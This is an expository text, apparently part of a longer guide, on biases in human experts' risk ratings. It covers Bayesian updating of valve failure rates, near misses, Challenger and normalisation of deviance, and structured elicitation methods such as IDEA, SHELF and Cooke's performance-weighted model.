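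Whether accountability helps depends on what people have to answer for and to whom. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it leads to more careful and self-critical thinking mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their view, not just about the outcome. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its opinion, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said.

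An engineer who will explain her reasoning next week to colleagues from another plant meets most of these conditions. An engineer who fears a public inquiry after an accident doesn't, because the investigators will know the outcome before they look at her reasoning. One who reports to a manager eager to launch, or to a safety committee eager to find faults, knows what her audience would like to hear. So we can't predict the effect of accountability from its amount alone.

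### Which direction to expect

Weber suggests that before giving an estimate, people should list the psychological and material rewards and punishments that they and others would attach to an estimate that is too high or too low. Whoever receives a risk rating can make the same list for the rater, preferably before seeing the rating.

The list suggests that an approver who will be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay would tend to rate risk high. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe drug regulators in that position. So would an engineer whose plant gets repair money when its risks look serious, and almost anyone in the months after a well-publicised accident. An owner with a launch date, or a builder whose reputation depends on the design, would tend to rate risk low. These effects should be stronger when the rater is unsure, since an engineer who knows the failure rate almost exactly can't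 adjust it much without saying something she knows to be false.

Many raters have reasons both to overstate and to understate a risk, and which reasons are stronger can depend on the document they are filling in. Suppose the valve engineer writes 6% in a request for repair money and, a month later with no new evidence, 0.17% in an application for an operating licence. She need not have changed her mind. Her best estimate is still 2.7%, and the formula gives 6% for that same belief with k = 9 in the first document and 0.17% with k = 1/9 in the second.

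## How experience changes the ratings

"Experience" can mean years in a profession, hours with one system, or feedback on past ratings, and each affects a rating differently. Hours with a system give the rater evidence about how often it fails, and she learns from feedback whether her ratings tend to be too high or too low. Years in a profession may bring a lot of both or very little. For example, an engineer with thirty years in her profession may have first seen a particular pump last month, and may never have learned whether any of her past ratings were right.

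### What a clean record should do

Suppose an engineer rates the chance that a new valve will stick as 5% per use, and the valve then works 100 times in a row. How far her rating should fall depends on how much evidence she had for the 5%. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a *Beta distribution*, which treats it as if it came from a certain number of earlier trials. If her 5% counts as 20 trials, she reasons as though she had already seen the valve stick once in 20 uses.

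After n further uses with k failures, her estimate should be

(1 + k)/(20 + n)

After 100 clean uses, her best estimate of the failure rate is 1/120, or about 0.8%, but she should still see about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 2.5%. This is consistent with the 3/n rule, by which 100 clean trials can't rule out a true rate of up to 3%. If one of the 100 uses fails, her estimate is 2/120, or about 1.7%.

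The same 100 uses should change a better-informed engineer's estimate much less. If her 5% came from 500 trials of very similar valves, her estimate should fall only to 25/600, or 4.2%. A rating that hardly changes after a run without failures may therefore be reasonable. To check whether it is, the person receiving the rating can ask the engineer, when she first gives it, how many trials she thinks it is worth.

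The formula assumes that every use, including the next one, carries the same chance of failure. That is wrong if the valve is wearing out, if the plant has moved it from water to chlorine, or if a supplier has changed the steel. If the old record is less relevant after a change but still useful, the engineer can give the old trials less weight. If she counts each of the 100 clean uses as a quarter of a trial, her estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The quarter is a judgement, but her colleagues can dispute it once she has written it down. If the valve stuck once because of a bad seal and the plant has since fitted a better one, she will overestimate the risk by still counting that failure in full.

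### What people do with the evidence

People don't update their estimates this neatly. Meyer and Booker (1990), in *Common Problems in the Elicitation and Analysis of Expert Opinion*, warn safety analysts that people will give the same failure rate whether they have seen one failure in 100 trials or one in 1,000. The engineer's formula gives 1.7% for the first record and 0.2% for the second. Someone who ignores the length of a record will tend to overrate the risk of a system with a long one. The conservatism that Edwards measured has a similar effect.

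In *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on decision-making, Bang and Frith (2017) expect the opposite error, because people overestimate rare events when they learn about them from others but underestimate them when they learn from their own experience. For example, a hypothetical patient who has read a medicine's leaflet might be too quick to blame the medicine for a symptom, while a doctor who has prescribed it for years might be too slow. However, laboratory experiments suggest that the effect of experience depends on whether one looks at what experienced people say or at what they do.

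People can overestimate the chance of a rare event without dreading it. Barron and Yechiam's experiment, in which students overestimated the chance of a large loss but kept risking it, also had a version in which the rare event was a win of 18 points. The 20 students in that version put the chance of winning at 21% on average, when it was actually 15%. At 21%, the gamble would have been worth 3.8 points a round, yet in the second half of the game they chose a certain 2.7 points in 77% of the rounds.

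#### Paying for accuracy

*The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* (Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2017) reports that telling people the true probability of a loss made almost no difference to their estimates. Forty students played a similar game with "15% chance of -20" on the screen throughout. They still put the chance of a loss on the next round at 28% on average, compared with 30% for students who had to learn it by playing.

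How people were paid made more difference. In a second experiment with 132 students, one group's pay depended only on their choices, and their average estimate was 33%. When pay depended on both choices and the accuracy of the estimates, the average was 26%. A third group made no choices and was paid only for accuracy, and their average was 16%, almost exactly right.

The first group is a little like a rater who is accountable for outcomes, and the third is like one who is accountable only for accuracy. But the third group also had nothing else to attend to, so payment alone can't explain the whole difference. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of payment better, and in that comparison paying for accuracy removed about two-fifths of the excess.

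Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, added an experiment with 240 people and found the same ordering. They suggested that estimates and choices differed because most people looked for patterns in a random sequence. Just after a loss, people thought another was unlikely, and their estimates rose as safe rounds went by. About 77% of participants gave estimates that followed a pattern of this kind.

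Suppose someone estimates the chance of a loss at 10% in seven rounds out of ten and at 60% in the other three. Their average estimate is 25%, well above the true chance. But the gamble is worth taking whenever the chance of a loss is below 15%, so they take it in the seven rounds when their estimate is 10%. Each choice fits the person's estimate in that round, but someone who saw only the averages would think the choices contradicted the person's beliefs.

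The participants estimated the probability of a loss at roughly double its true value, but they remembered the losses fairly well. When asked afterwards how many they had seen, they said about 15 on average, and the actual number was 18. An analyst could ask an operator how many times a valve stuck last year before asking how likely it is to stick next time, and treat a large gap between the two answers as a reason to question the rating. The participants were students playing for a few dollars, so the size of the gap may be different in a power station.

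### Junior and senior staff

Experience seems to make people more confident but not more accurate. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* (Yang, Thompson and Bland, 2012) compared 34 nurses, with an average of about 12 years' experience, with 63 student nurses. Each participant judged whether 25 simulated patients, modelled on real emergency admissions, were at risk of a critical event such as a cardiac arrest, and stated how confident they were in each answer.

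| | Experienced nurses | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 73% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, in points | +6.6 | −1.1 |
| Median calibration score (0 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The test may have given experience little chance to help. The nurses saw five vital signs and a mannequin, so they couldn't use a patient's colour or manner. In eight of the 25 cases, the standard early-warning score didn't match what had happened to the real patient, which means a nurse who read the signs perfectly would often have been wrong.

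Yang and colleagues measured confidence in a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't show whether senior nurses rate risks higher or lower. A nurse who is 80% sure that a patient is safe implies a 20% risk, and a student who is 73% sure implies 27%. If both are instead that sure the patient is in danger, the nurse's implied risk is higher. More confidence should therefore push ratings towards the ends of the scale. When a harm is rare and most cases look safe, senior staff would mostly give lower ratings than juniors, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

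Other comparisons also concern confidence or skill more than whether ratings are too high or too low. Yang and colleagues cite two studies in which more experienced trainee doctors were more likely to be overconfident, and an older study in which experienced clinicians judged no better than graduate students. These results are no reason to raise or lower a rating just because the rater is senior.

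One likely reason is that years in a job don't guarantee feedback. Meyer and Booker write that feedback improves calibration only when it is immediate, frequent and specific to the task, and that even then it reduces biases without removing them. Weather forecasters get that kind of feedback, but an engineer who rates the risk of a reactor accident may go a whole career without any.

### Near misses

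A *near miss* is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. Suppose a valve on a chlorine line sticks open, and a technician who happens to be standing next to it closes the line by hand. The plant manager may conclude that his staff can deal with a stuck valve, and he may also conclude that people would have died if the technician had been at lunch.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers often fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.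 The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

Professional training may not protect against this. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research on floods and hurricanes in which professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions after a near miss. However, *Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, claims that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings.

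The effect doesn't always appear outside experiments. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. *Close encounters* cites a study that found the needless evacuation only slightly affected what people did when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

Dillon believes that near misses change how dangerous a hazard feels, not how likely people think it is. If she is right, a manager may still write 1% in the risk register after a valve sticks, but quietly cancel the safety drills. Anyone who looks only at the ratings would miss this change, so it helps to check whether the precautions have changed too.

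A clean record can also be misleading if it includes near misses. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA paper, points out that a programme with many near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single unusual failure. Suppose one programme flies 50 times without a loss but has ten near misses, each with a 20% chance of destroying the vehicle. On average, ten such near misses would cause two losses, and the chance of escaping all ten is only about 11%. Another programme that flies 50 times with no near misses and one loss would look less reliable if only losses were counted.

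A rough correction is to count each near miss as a fraction of a failure, much as Brito and colleagues did with the faults on Autosub3. If five of the 100 uses the engineer counted as clean were near misses, each with a 20% chance of ending in failure, together they count as one failure. Her estimate should then be 1.7%, twice what she would get by treating all 100 as successes. But the 20% is itself a risk rating, and someone who sees near misses as proof that the system is strong will set it too low.

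### When a fault becomes normal

A long clean record can turn an overestimate into an underestimate if it leads people to take less care. Suppose the valve's true failure rate is 1% per use with weekly inspections, so the engineer's initial rating of 5% is five times too high. After 100 clean uses, her rating is a fairly accurate 0.8%. The plant then decides monthly inspections are enough, and the true rate rises to 3%. There is still about a 22% chance that the next 50 uses will be clean. If they are, applying the formula correctly gives 0.6%, a fifth of the true rate, because the formula doesn't account for the change in inspections.

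The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a more gradual version in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The Space Shuttle's solid rockets had rubber seals in their joints, which hot gas was not supposed to damage. When engineers found erosion on a seal after the second flight, in 1981, they analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and kept flying. Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis. Later, slightly worse damage seemed close to what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*.

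People often use "normalisation of deviance" more loosely than Vaughan does. Literary Hub's *How we prepare for the worst case scenario or fail to* defines it as a tendency to ignore near misses. But the engineers in Vaughan's account studied the erosion, documented it and followed their organisation's procedures for accepting it. A plant that has analysed a fault many times may therefore still have the problem if its analyses only record that the system survived the fault and don't explain it. NASA claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had eroded only a third of a seal's thickness. Feynman objected that the seal wasn't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint.

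Critics think Vaughan's account gives too little weight to power. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Challenger flew because managers overruled engineers, not because of culture. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the rockets recommended waiting for warmer weather, and their managers reversed the recommendation under pressure from NASA. At least some of the people who worked most closely on the seals had not come to see the danger as normal, so Vaughan's account explains the earlier flights better than the decision to launch Challenger.

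Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators study accepted faults after a disaster and rarely count those that never hurt anyone. Accepting some of those faults must have been right, since an engineer who learns that a noise is harmless should stop worrying about it.

### After an accident

The evidence is mixed on whether risk ratings rise after an accident. Meyer and Booker write that people give a higher frequency for a rare event if they have lived through one. In Barron and Yechiam's game, however, students put the chance of a large loss at 18% just after suffering or seeing one, and at 28% otherwise. They became less willing to take the gamble after such a loss, even though they rated another as less likely.

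Barron and Yechiam found the same split outside the laboratory. They asked 85 Israeli students about a recent period in which suicide bombers had attacked on 71 of 700 days. On a five-point scale, one group rated their caution at 3.56 on the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day without one. Another group rated the chance of an attack at 2.21 after a fatal attack and 3.52 after a day without one. Attacks were actually almost twice as likely on the day after an attack, though that difference could be due to chance.

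These findings may not conflict with Meyer and Booker's. The students judged whether another event would follow immediately, and a person can think that unlikely while believing that such events are more common than she once thought. Most risk ratings cover a year or more. The students also had no responsibility for preventing attacks, so they lacked the reasons to rate high that an accountable engineer has after an accident, when she faces investigators and a nervous employer.

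The valve formula can be used to check the size of the jump. If the valve sticks for the first time after 100 clean uses, the engineer's rating should roughly double, from 1/120 to 2/121, or about 1.7%. A tenfold increase would be an overreaction if she has learned only that the valve failed once.

But suppose the investigation also finds that the supplier had switched to a cheaper steel the week before. The 100 clean uses were effectively of a different valve, and the new one has failed on its first use. If the engineer starts again from her original 5%, her estimate becomes 2/21, or nearly 10%. A jump from 0.8% to nearly 10% is then reasonable, and so is a sharp fall once the plant goes back to the old steel.

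### How to read a falling rating

When a rating falls, the user should first compare the size of the fall with the amount of new evidence. If the original 5% rating carries as much weight as 20 trials, lowering it to 0.5% requires 180 clean uses. If the log contains only 40, the rating should still be about 1.7%, and the engineer needs some other reason for going lower, which could be a redesign, a test to destruction or an inspection that found no wear. "We've never had any trouble with it" doesn't justify a lower rating, because the 40 clean uses already account for that.

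An engineer who is learning from the system's record can also show that the clean uses took place under conditions like those of the uses to come. It is a bad sign if the plant has relaxed its inspections or changed what it counts as a fault. For example, if it used to report any valve that took more than two seconds to close and now allows four, the number of reported faults may fall while the valves get worse.

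A drop in near-miss reports is ambiguous for a similar reason. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research in which people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. Patient Safety Learning's *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (2021) summarises a study in which radiotherapy staff reported some kinds of near miss more than others, and their willingness to report depended partly on whether they felt safe speaking up. Fewer reports may therefore mean fewer near misses, or a manager who doesn't want to hear about them. The plant can check by comparing the reports with data that doesn't depend on staff speaking up, such as automatic records of how long each valve took to close.

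When the engineer lowers her rating, the user can also ask what would make her raise it again. She might write that she would go back to 2% if any valve took more than three seconds to close. If one then takes four seconds and she keeps her rating at 0.5%, she should be able to point to something she has learned about the valve since she wrote that. If her only new argument is that the valve closed in the end, she is treating a near miss as a success.

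## Asking for an estimate without the safety margin

The valve engineer who writes 6% in a repair request and 0.17% in a licence application has a best estimate of 2.7%, but neither form requires it. *Elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining such estimates from experts. Most elicitation methods aim to reduce honest errors such as overconfidence. With an accountable rater, the analyst must also keep the safety margin out of the estimate, which is harder because the rater may have good reasons to include it.

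Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found little empirical support for most of the choices those guidelines recommend. The guidelines agreed fully on only a few points, such as testing the questions on a small group first and recording the experts' reasons.

### Before anyone gives a number

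A question about risk has to specify the harm, the period and the conditions. Even careful analysts miss ambiguities in their own questions. In 2017, the Australian Department of Defence asked a panel how many aircraft of a new type, code-named Skua, it should expect to lose. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues report in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability. Application and evidence for structured elicitation protocols* that the team questioning the panel had to split one question in two because experts had read it in two equally valid ways. The team also switched from ratios to counts because people weren't sure which quantities they were comparing. "Out of 1,000 valves like this one, how many will stick within a year?" is less likely to confuse people than "What is the relative failure rate?"

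The panel should include both accountable and independent raters. Accountable raters know the system best, and asking both groups the same question lets the analyst measure the gap between their answers. Almost none of the studies of engineers and doctors made this comparison. Bojke and colleagues also recommend recording conflicts of interest, since a consultant who hopes for more work from the plant isn't fully independent.

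A small panel can reveal only a large difference between groups. If individual raters typically differ from their group's average by a factor of three, the averages of two groups of five would have to differ about fivefold to make chance an unlikely explanation. Most guidelines suggest five to ten experts in total, which is enough for a combined estimate but not for a precise comparison.

Seniority is a poor basis for choosing whom to ask for estimates. According to *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, age, experience and publications are very weak predictors of how good a person's estimates will be. The best predictor is the person's record on closely related questions, but analysts rarely have it.

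### The questions, in order

Before the engineer considers her own valve, she should give the base rate, which is how often valves of that type stick. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend asking for base rates separately because people who neglect them can usually correct the mistake when the question is split up. The Skua questions had a comparison built in. Experts had to suppose that a foreign air force with a fleet of the same size had lost a certain number of aircraft to a cause such as inexperienced crews, and then estimate how many Australia would lose to that cause.

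But a figure in the question can act as an *anchor*, a number that pulls estimates towards it even when it is irrelevant. The IDEA guide therefore advises analysts to hold back background data until the experts have given a first estimate. A reasonable compromise is to have the engineer write down her own base rate before she sees the plant's records. If she writes 5% and the records show 1%, part of any overestimate for this valve comes from her base rate.

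Next she gives the lowest plausible failure rate, then the highest, then her best estimate. Starting with the extremes makes her consider why the rate might be unusually low or high before she settles on a figure. She then says how confident she is that her range contains the true rate.

The analyst converts everyone's range to the same level of confidence. If B is the best estimate, L the low one, U the high one, C the stated confidence and S the level the analyst wants, the new limits are

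B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C

If an engineer gives a low estimate of 1%, a best estimate of 2% and a high estimate of 5%, with 60% confidence, the range at 90% confidence is 0.5% to 6.5%. The guide cites an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level than when the analyst set it. For the probability of a single event, such as an explosion at one named plant this year, the guide leaves out the confidence question because few people can say how sure they are of a probability.

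The IDEA protocol doesn't define "best", so an expert may give a mean, a median or the single most likely value. The Skua team told its experts that it would treat the figure as a median. An analyst who treats everything above the valve engineer's median of 1% as a safety margin will rate the risk well below her mean of 2.7%.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest testing a median with an imaginary bet. If an engineer gives 6% as her median, the analyst offers her the same prize for betting correctly that the true rate is below 6% or that it is above. She won't mind which bet she gets if she really believes 6% is the midpoint, but if she quickly chooses "below", her figure contains a safety margin. They report that most experts prefer one side and are then easily persuaded to move the figure.

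The engineer should give her estimate first, say 2.7%. Only then should she add the figure the plant should plan for, perhaps 6%, and the risk at which she would take the valve out of service, perhaps 1%. Her reader then knows that she wants the valve replaced and that she hasn't inflated the estimate to get it done. Someone else may also set the acceptable risk, as happened with Autosub3.

The case for separating these questions is mostly common sense. An engineer who can record her caution separately has less need to add it to her estimate. That should help if she pads her figures on purpose, but it won't help if she has come to believe the padded figures.

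### Two private rounds

Experts should answer alone before they hear what anyone else thinks. In 2011, the sociologist Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students factual questions several times and let some of them see the others' answers. Those students' estimates moved closer together, but the group became no more accurate. A narrow spread of estimates after an open discussion can therefore give false reassurance.

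Discussion is still useful for finding misunderstandings and sharing evidence. In an example from the IDEA guide, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. One expert's estimate raised the group average to 10.16, although nobody else had gone above 0.5. After the discussion, that expert and two others changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14.

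The facilitator should ask what could make the risk higher than people think and what could make it lower. The Autosub3 researchers questioned only the high ratings. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe an older procedure, from a risk study of nuclear power plants, in which experts discuss their methods but don't discuss their probabilities until each has given an estimate privately.

Evidence that a second round helps is mixed. In the Skua study, eight of the nine experts whose answers the team could score gave 90% ranges that contained the truth more often after the discussion, with a typical gain of 18 percentage points. But six of the nine still failed a standard test of accuracy. In an experiment by Bojke and colleagues, people who revised their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers were no more or less accurate than people who didn't. But those participants may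 have had little to learn from one another, because the researchers had used a simulation to standardise what they knew, and the summary didn't include reasons for the answers.

Averaging the answers helped the Skua panel more than discussion did. In the first round, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the true answer to only five of 14 test questions. Combining all nine experts' answers with equal weight produced ranges that contained the true answer to 13. The sample is small partly because 11 of the 20 participants had looked up or already knew at least one of the answers.

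### What three protocols do with disagreement

Five raters put the annual chance of a chlorine leak at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 10%. The protocol determines what the user receives.

*IDEA* stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts give private estimates, discuss them and give private estimates again. The analyst averages the second set, so the experts don't have to agree. If no one changes their estimate, the result is 3.2%.

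*SHELF*, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgements. A facilitator then helps the group agree on a single probability distribution, which should represent what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The rater who estimated 10% has to persuade the others or give way. Asking about an impartial observer might help accountable raters set aside which estimate they would be willing to sign, but the need to agree gives a forceful colleague more influence. Bojke and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can also erase real differences between experts.

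Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. If only the rater who estimated 10% does well on them, the combined estimate could be 10%.

| | Treatment of the rater at 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA | Explains the figure, answers again and counts for one-fifth | 3.2% if nobody moves |
| SHELF | Argues for the figure until the group agrees | Whatever the group settles on |
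| Cooke's model | Counts according to performance on seed questions | Anywhere from 1% to 10% |

An analyst can also give an outlier less weight because few other experts share the outlier's view. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) quotes US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on earthquake risk, under which an outlier on a panel of five might receive a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. That weight would lower the chlorine estimate to 1.6%. Reducing the weight is a sensible way to describe what experts in general think, but it doesn't show that the outlier is wrong.

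The result also depends on how the analyst averages the estimates. IDEA usually averages the low, best and high figures separately. If one rater's range is 1–2% and another's is 8–9%, the average is 4.5–5.5%, a range neither rater believes. Averaging their full probability distributions keeps both ranges in the result. The IDEA guide acknowledges two large studies in which the simpler method did worse, but keeps it because it is quick and easy to explain.

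### Cooke's two scores

For each seed question, an expert gives three figures. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The figures create four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across the seed questions.

The *calibration score* measures how well the results fit that pattern. If there are N questions, and s is the share of true values that fell in a band where p was expected, the analyst calculates

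2N Σ s ln(s/p)

and looks up how often a result at least that large would occur by chance if the expert's probabilities were right. (The statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.) With ten seed questions, an engineer who has five true values in each of the middle bands scores 0.55. A colleague who tends to overestimate might have four true values below her lowest figure, four between that and her median, and two just above her median. She scores 0.006.

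An expert's *information score* is higher when she concentrates her probability in a narrow range. It doesn't depend on the true values, so anyone can raise it by giving narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score, and is zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off. Calibration usually determines the weights because it varies far more than information. Even if the colleague's information score were three times as high as the engineer's, the engineer would receive about 97% of the weight.

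Neither score shows whether someone rates too high or too low. The colleague would also have scored 0.006 if her errors had gone the other way, so the analyst has to check which bands the true values fell in. In a study of Dutch office rents, only four of 16 true values were above the group's median, which suggests the group tended to guess too high. The model gave all the weight to one portfolio manager, whose calibration score was 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the equally weighted group. Yet the group's medians were slightly closer to the actual rents, because the model doesn't directly reward accurate best estimates.

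Seed questions can also fail to detect padding by accountable raters. An engineer can answer ten questions about other plants honestly, because nobody will blame her for those plants, and then pad the estimate for her own valve. Her good score would give the padded estimate more weight. Seed questions about past failures of her own equipment would be a better test, if she doesn't already know the answers.

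### Do performance weights beat a simple average?

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 expert panels. On the product of the two scores, performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one panel, and better than both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 panels. But they tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, which gives performance weights an advantage. The Skua team also found that performance weights did better, but its test had the same problem and used only 14 questions.

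A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and check them on the rest. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, did this in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time, and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method. If an expert does badly on one question, leaving it out raises her weight, and the analyst tests that higher weight on the question she got wrong.

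Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger comparison in 2017, using 33 newer studies. In each study, they used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good. Equal weights were better calibrated on the test questions, but performance weights scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower.

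Someone deciding whether a plant is safe may prefer a wide range that contains the truth to a narrow one that misses it. Equal weights are also easier to defend when there are few good seed questions. Bojke and colleagues, including Colson, recommend equal weights for assessing health technologies. Neither side can check its method against many of the questions that panels were set up to answer, because analysts turn to experts mainly when they can't observe the answers.

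### When honesty gives the best score

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring probabilities under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one. If an engineer believes that a valve has a 2% chance of sticking, her expected scores for reporting 2% and 10% are

Report 2%: 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196
Report 10%: 0.02 × 0.90² + 0.98 × 0.10² = 0.0260

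Lower scores are better, so she should report 2%. In general, if she believes p and reports r, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r = p. Cooke's weights have a similar property over a large number of questions, so an expert who wants the most influence should state what she believes.

The engineer's employer may also blame her if the valve sticks. Let that blame be B(1 − r), so that it is greatest if she had reported no risk and zero if she had reported 100%. B is measured in the same units as the Brier score, whose worst value is 1. Her expected total penalty is

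p(1 − p) + (r − p)² + pB(1 − r)

and the report that minimizes it is r = p(1 + B/2), up to a maximum of 100%. If B is 8, she should report 10% even though she believes 2%. To bring her report down to 2.2%, her employer would have to make the score count for 40 times as much. A small bonus for accuracy is therefore unlikely to outweigh the fear of losing a career.

Proper scores are also weak incentives when the harm is rare. Reporting 10% instead of 2% adds only 0.0064 to the engineer's expected score. Proper scores work best on a large batch of ordinary predictions, such as which pumps will need repairs this year, where the score matters and no single failure will ruin anyone.

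### Answerable for the reasoning or the result

If blame for accidents distorts ratings, an employer can try to hold people accountable for how they reached a rating rather than for whether an accident happens. In experiments published in 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people who expected to justify their procedure made better probability judgements than people who expected to be judged only on the results. This fits the conclusions of Lerner and Tetlock's review.

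In 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported the reverse from a longer experiment, a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters answerable for accuracy did better than those answerable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those answerable for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people. Making forecasters answerable for both gave some of the benefits of each.

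The tournament judged people on their accuracy over many questions, so a forecaster who said 2% lost very little if one unlikely event happened. An engineer who says 2% may be punished if a valve failure then kills someone. The tournament's results support scoring her over a batch of predictions, but not punishing her for one accident.

An employer could combine these lessons by telling the engineer, before she forms an opinion, that colleagues from another plant will question her reasoning. It could also score her yearly predictions as a batch and promise not to discipline her for an honest rating that turns out badly, though it can't make that promise on behalf of a court or a public inquiry. Judging people by their reasoning can also encourage them to give long justifications for a figure they had already chosen. To guard against this, the employer could have them record, before the discussion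 starts, what evidence would change their figure.

### Signs that something has gone wrong

#### Detailed scenarios

A vivid account of how something could go wrong can make it seem more likely, although each added detail rules out some of the ways it could happen. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. *Bias and noise in security risk assessments* (De Wit, Pieters and van Gelder, 2023) tested for it in 166 security professionals between September 2020 and February 2021.

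In one case, participants imagined running security at a drug company and estimated the chance that someone would steal its intellectual property in the coming year, giving an average of 57.1%. Others read a version that specified the type of attacker, the method and a focus on Covid-19 research, and their average was 69.6%. In a second case, about ransomware or drug smuggling, added detail barely changed the average (56.3% without it and 57.5% with it).

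The people who read the detailed version of the first case read the short version of the second, so a difference between the two groups could have exaggerated one result and hidden the other. Averaging the two cases cancels that difference and leaves an effect of about seven percentage points. Some of the increase in the first case may also have been reasonable, because the mention of Covid-19 research implied that the company did such work, which made it an attractive target at the time.

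In a third case, participants compared the two descriptions directly. After reading about an attempted theft, 74.5% thought it more likely that organised criminals were trying to steal Covid-19 research than that organised criminals were behind the attack at all. That can't be right if they took the words literally, but some may have taken the shorter description to mean criminals who wanted something else.

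The answers also varied widely, from 0% to 100% for the short version of the first case, so the company's choice of professional could matter far more than the amount of detail in the question. These results don't show whether the professionals' ratings were too high on average, because the companies were imaginary and there was no true answer.

An analyst can catch the fallacy by asking first about the general event and then about the share of cases that follow each path. If a rater puts the chance of any theft at 10% and thinks insiders commit 30% of thefts, her answers imply a 3% chance of insider theft. If she separately puts that chance at 12%, the analyst can point out the contradiction. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that few people defend such mistakes once they see them.

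#### A senior voice

Suppose five engineers privately estimate a risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%, and the 10% comes from the head of the plant. After a discussion, their estimates are 6%, 7%, 7%, 8% and 10%. If the notes show that the head described a new inspection report, the change may be justified. If they show only that the head is worried, the others have probably deferred to rank, and the analyst should report the private estimates as well. Deference can also lower estimates when a senior manager is confident that a system is safe.

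The IDEA guide recommends code names, which make it harder to tell whose estimate is whose. In a small team, people can often still guess. The facilitator can also ask the most senior person to speak last, or to leave the room while the others discuss their reasons.

#### Identical round numbers

When 40 different components are all rated 5%, the raters probably haven't judged each one separately. They may have copied last year's form or chosen the highest figure that doesn't trigger an inspection. Raters can also use 50% to mean "I don't know", as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999. That may explain some of the ten 50% ratings for repairs to the Explorer submarine.

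A rater who can't distinguish 4% from 6% is right to give a round number rather than 4.7%. To find out whether the raters can tell the components apart, the analyst can ask them to rank the components from most to least likely to fail, then estimate how many times more likely the first is to fail than the last. If they say 20 times, the components can't all have a 5% risk.

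## Correcting ratings after they are given

Sometimes an analyst can't go back to the raters. The engineers who filled in a risk register may have retired, or a regulator may have only the figures in an old licence application. If the raters are still available, it is better to ask them for their best estimates, because they know which figures contain a margin. But good questions don't remove every bias, so an analyst with a long record of someone's past ratings may want to correct even the carefully elicited ones. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) cites five studies in which training reduced overconfidence but never eliminated it.

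### A constant shift

The simplest correction shifts the log-odds of every rating by the same amount. The *log-odds* of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20 and 90% has +2.20.

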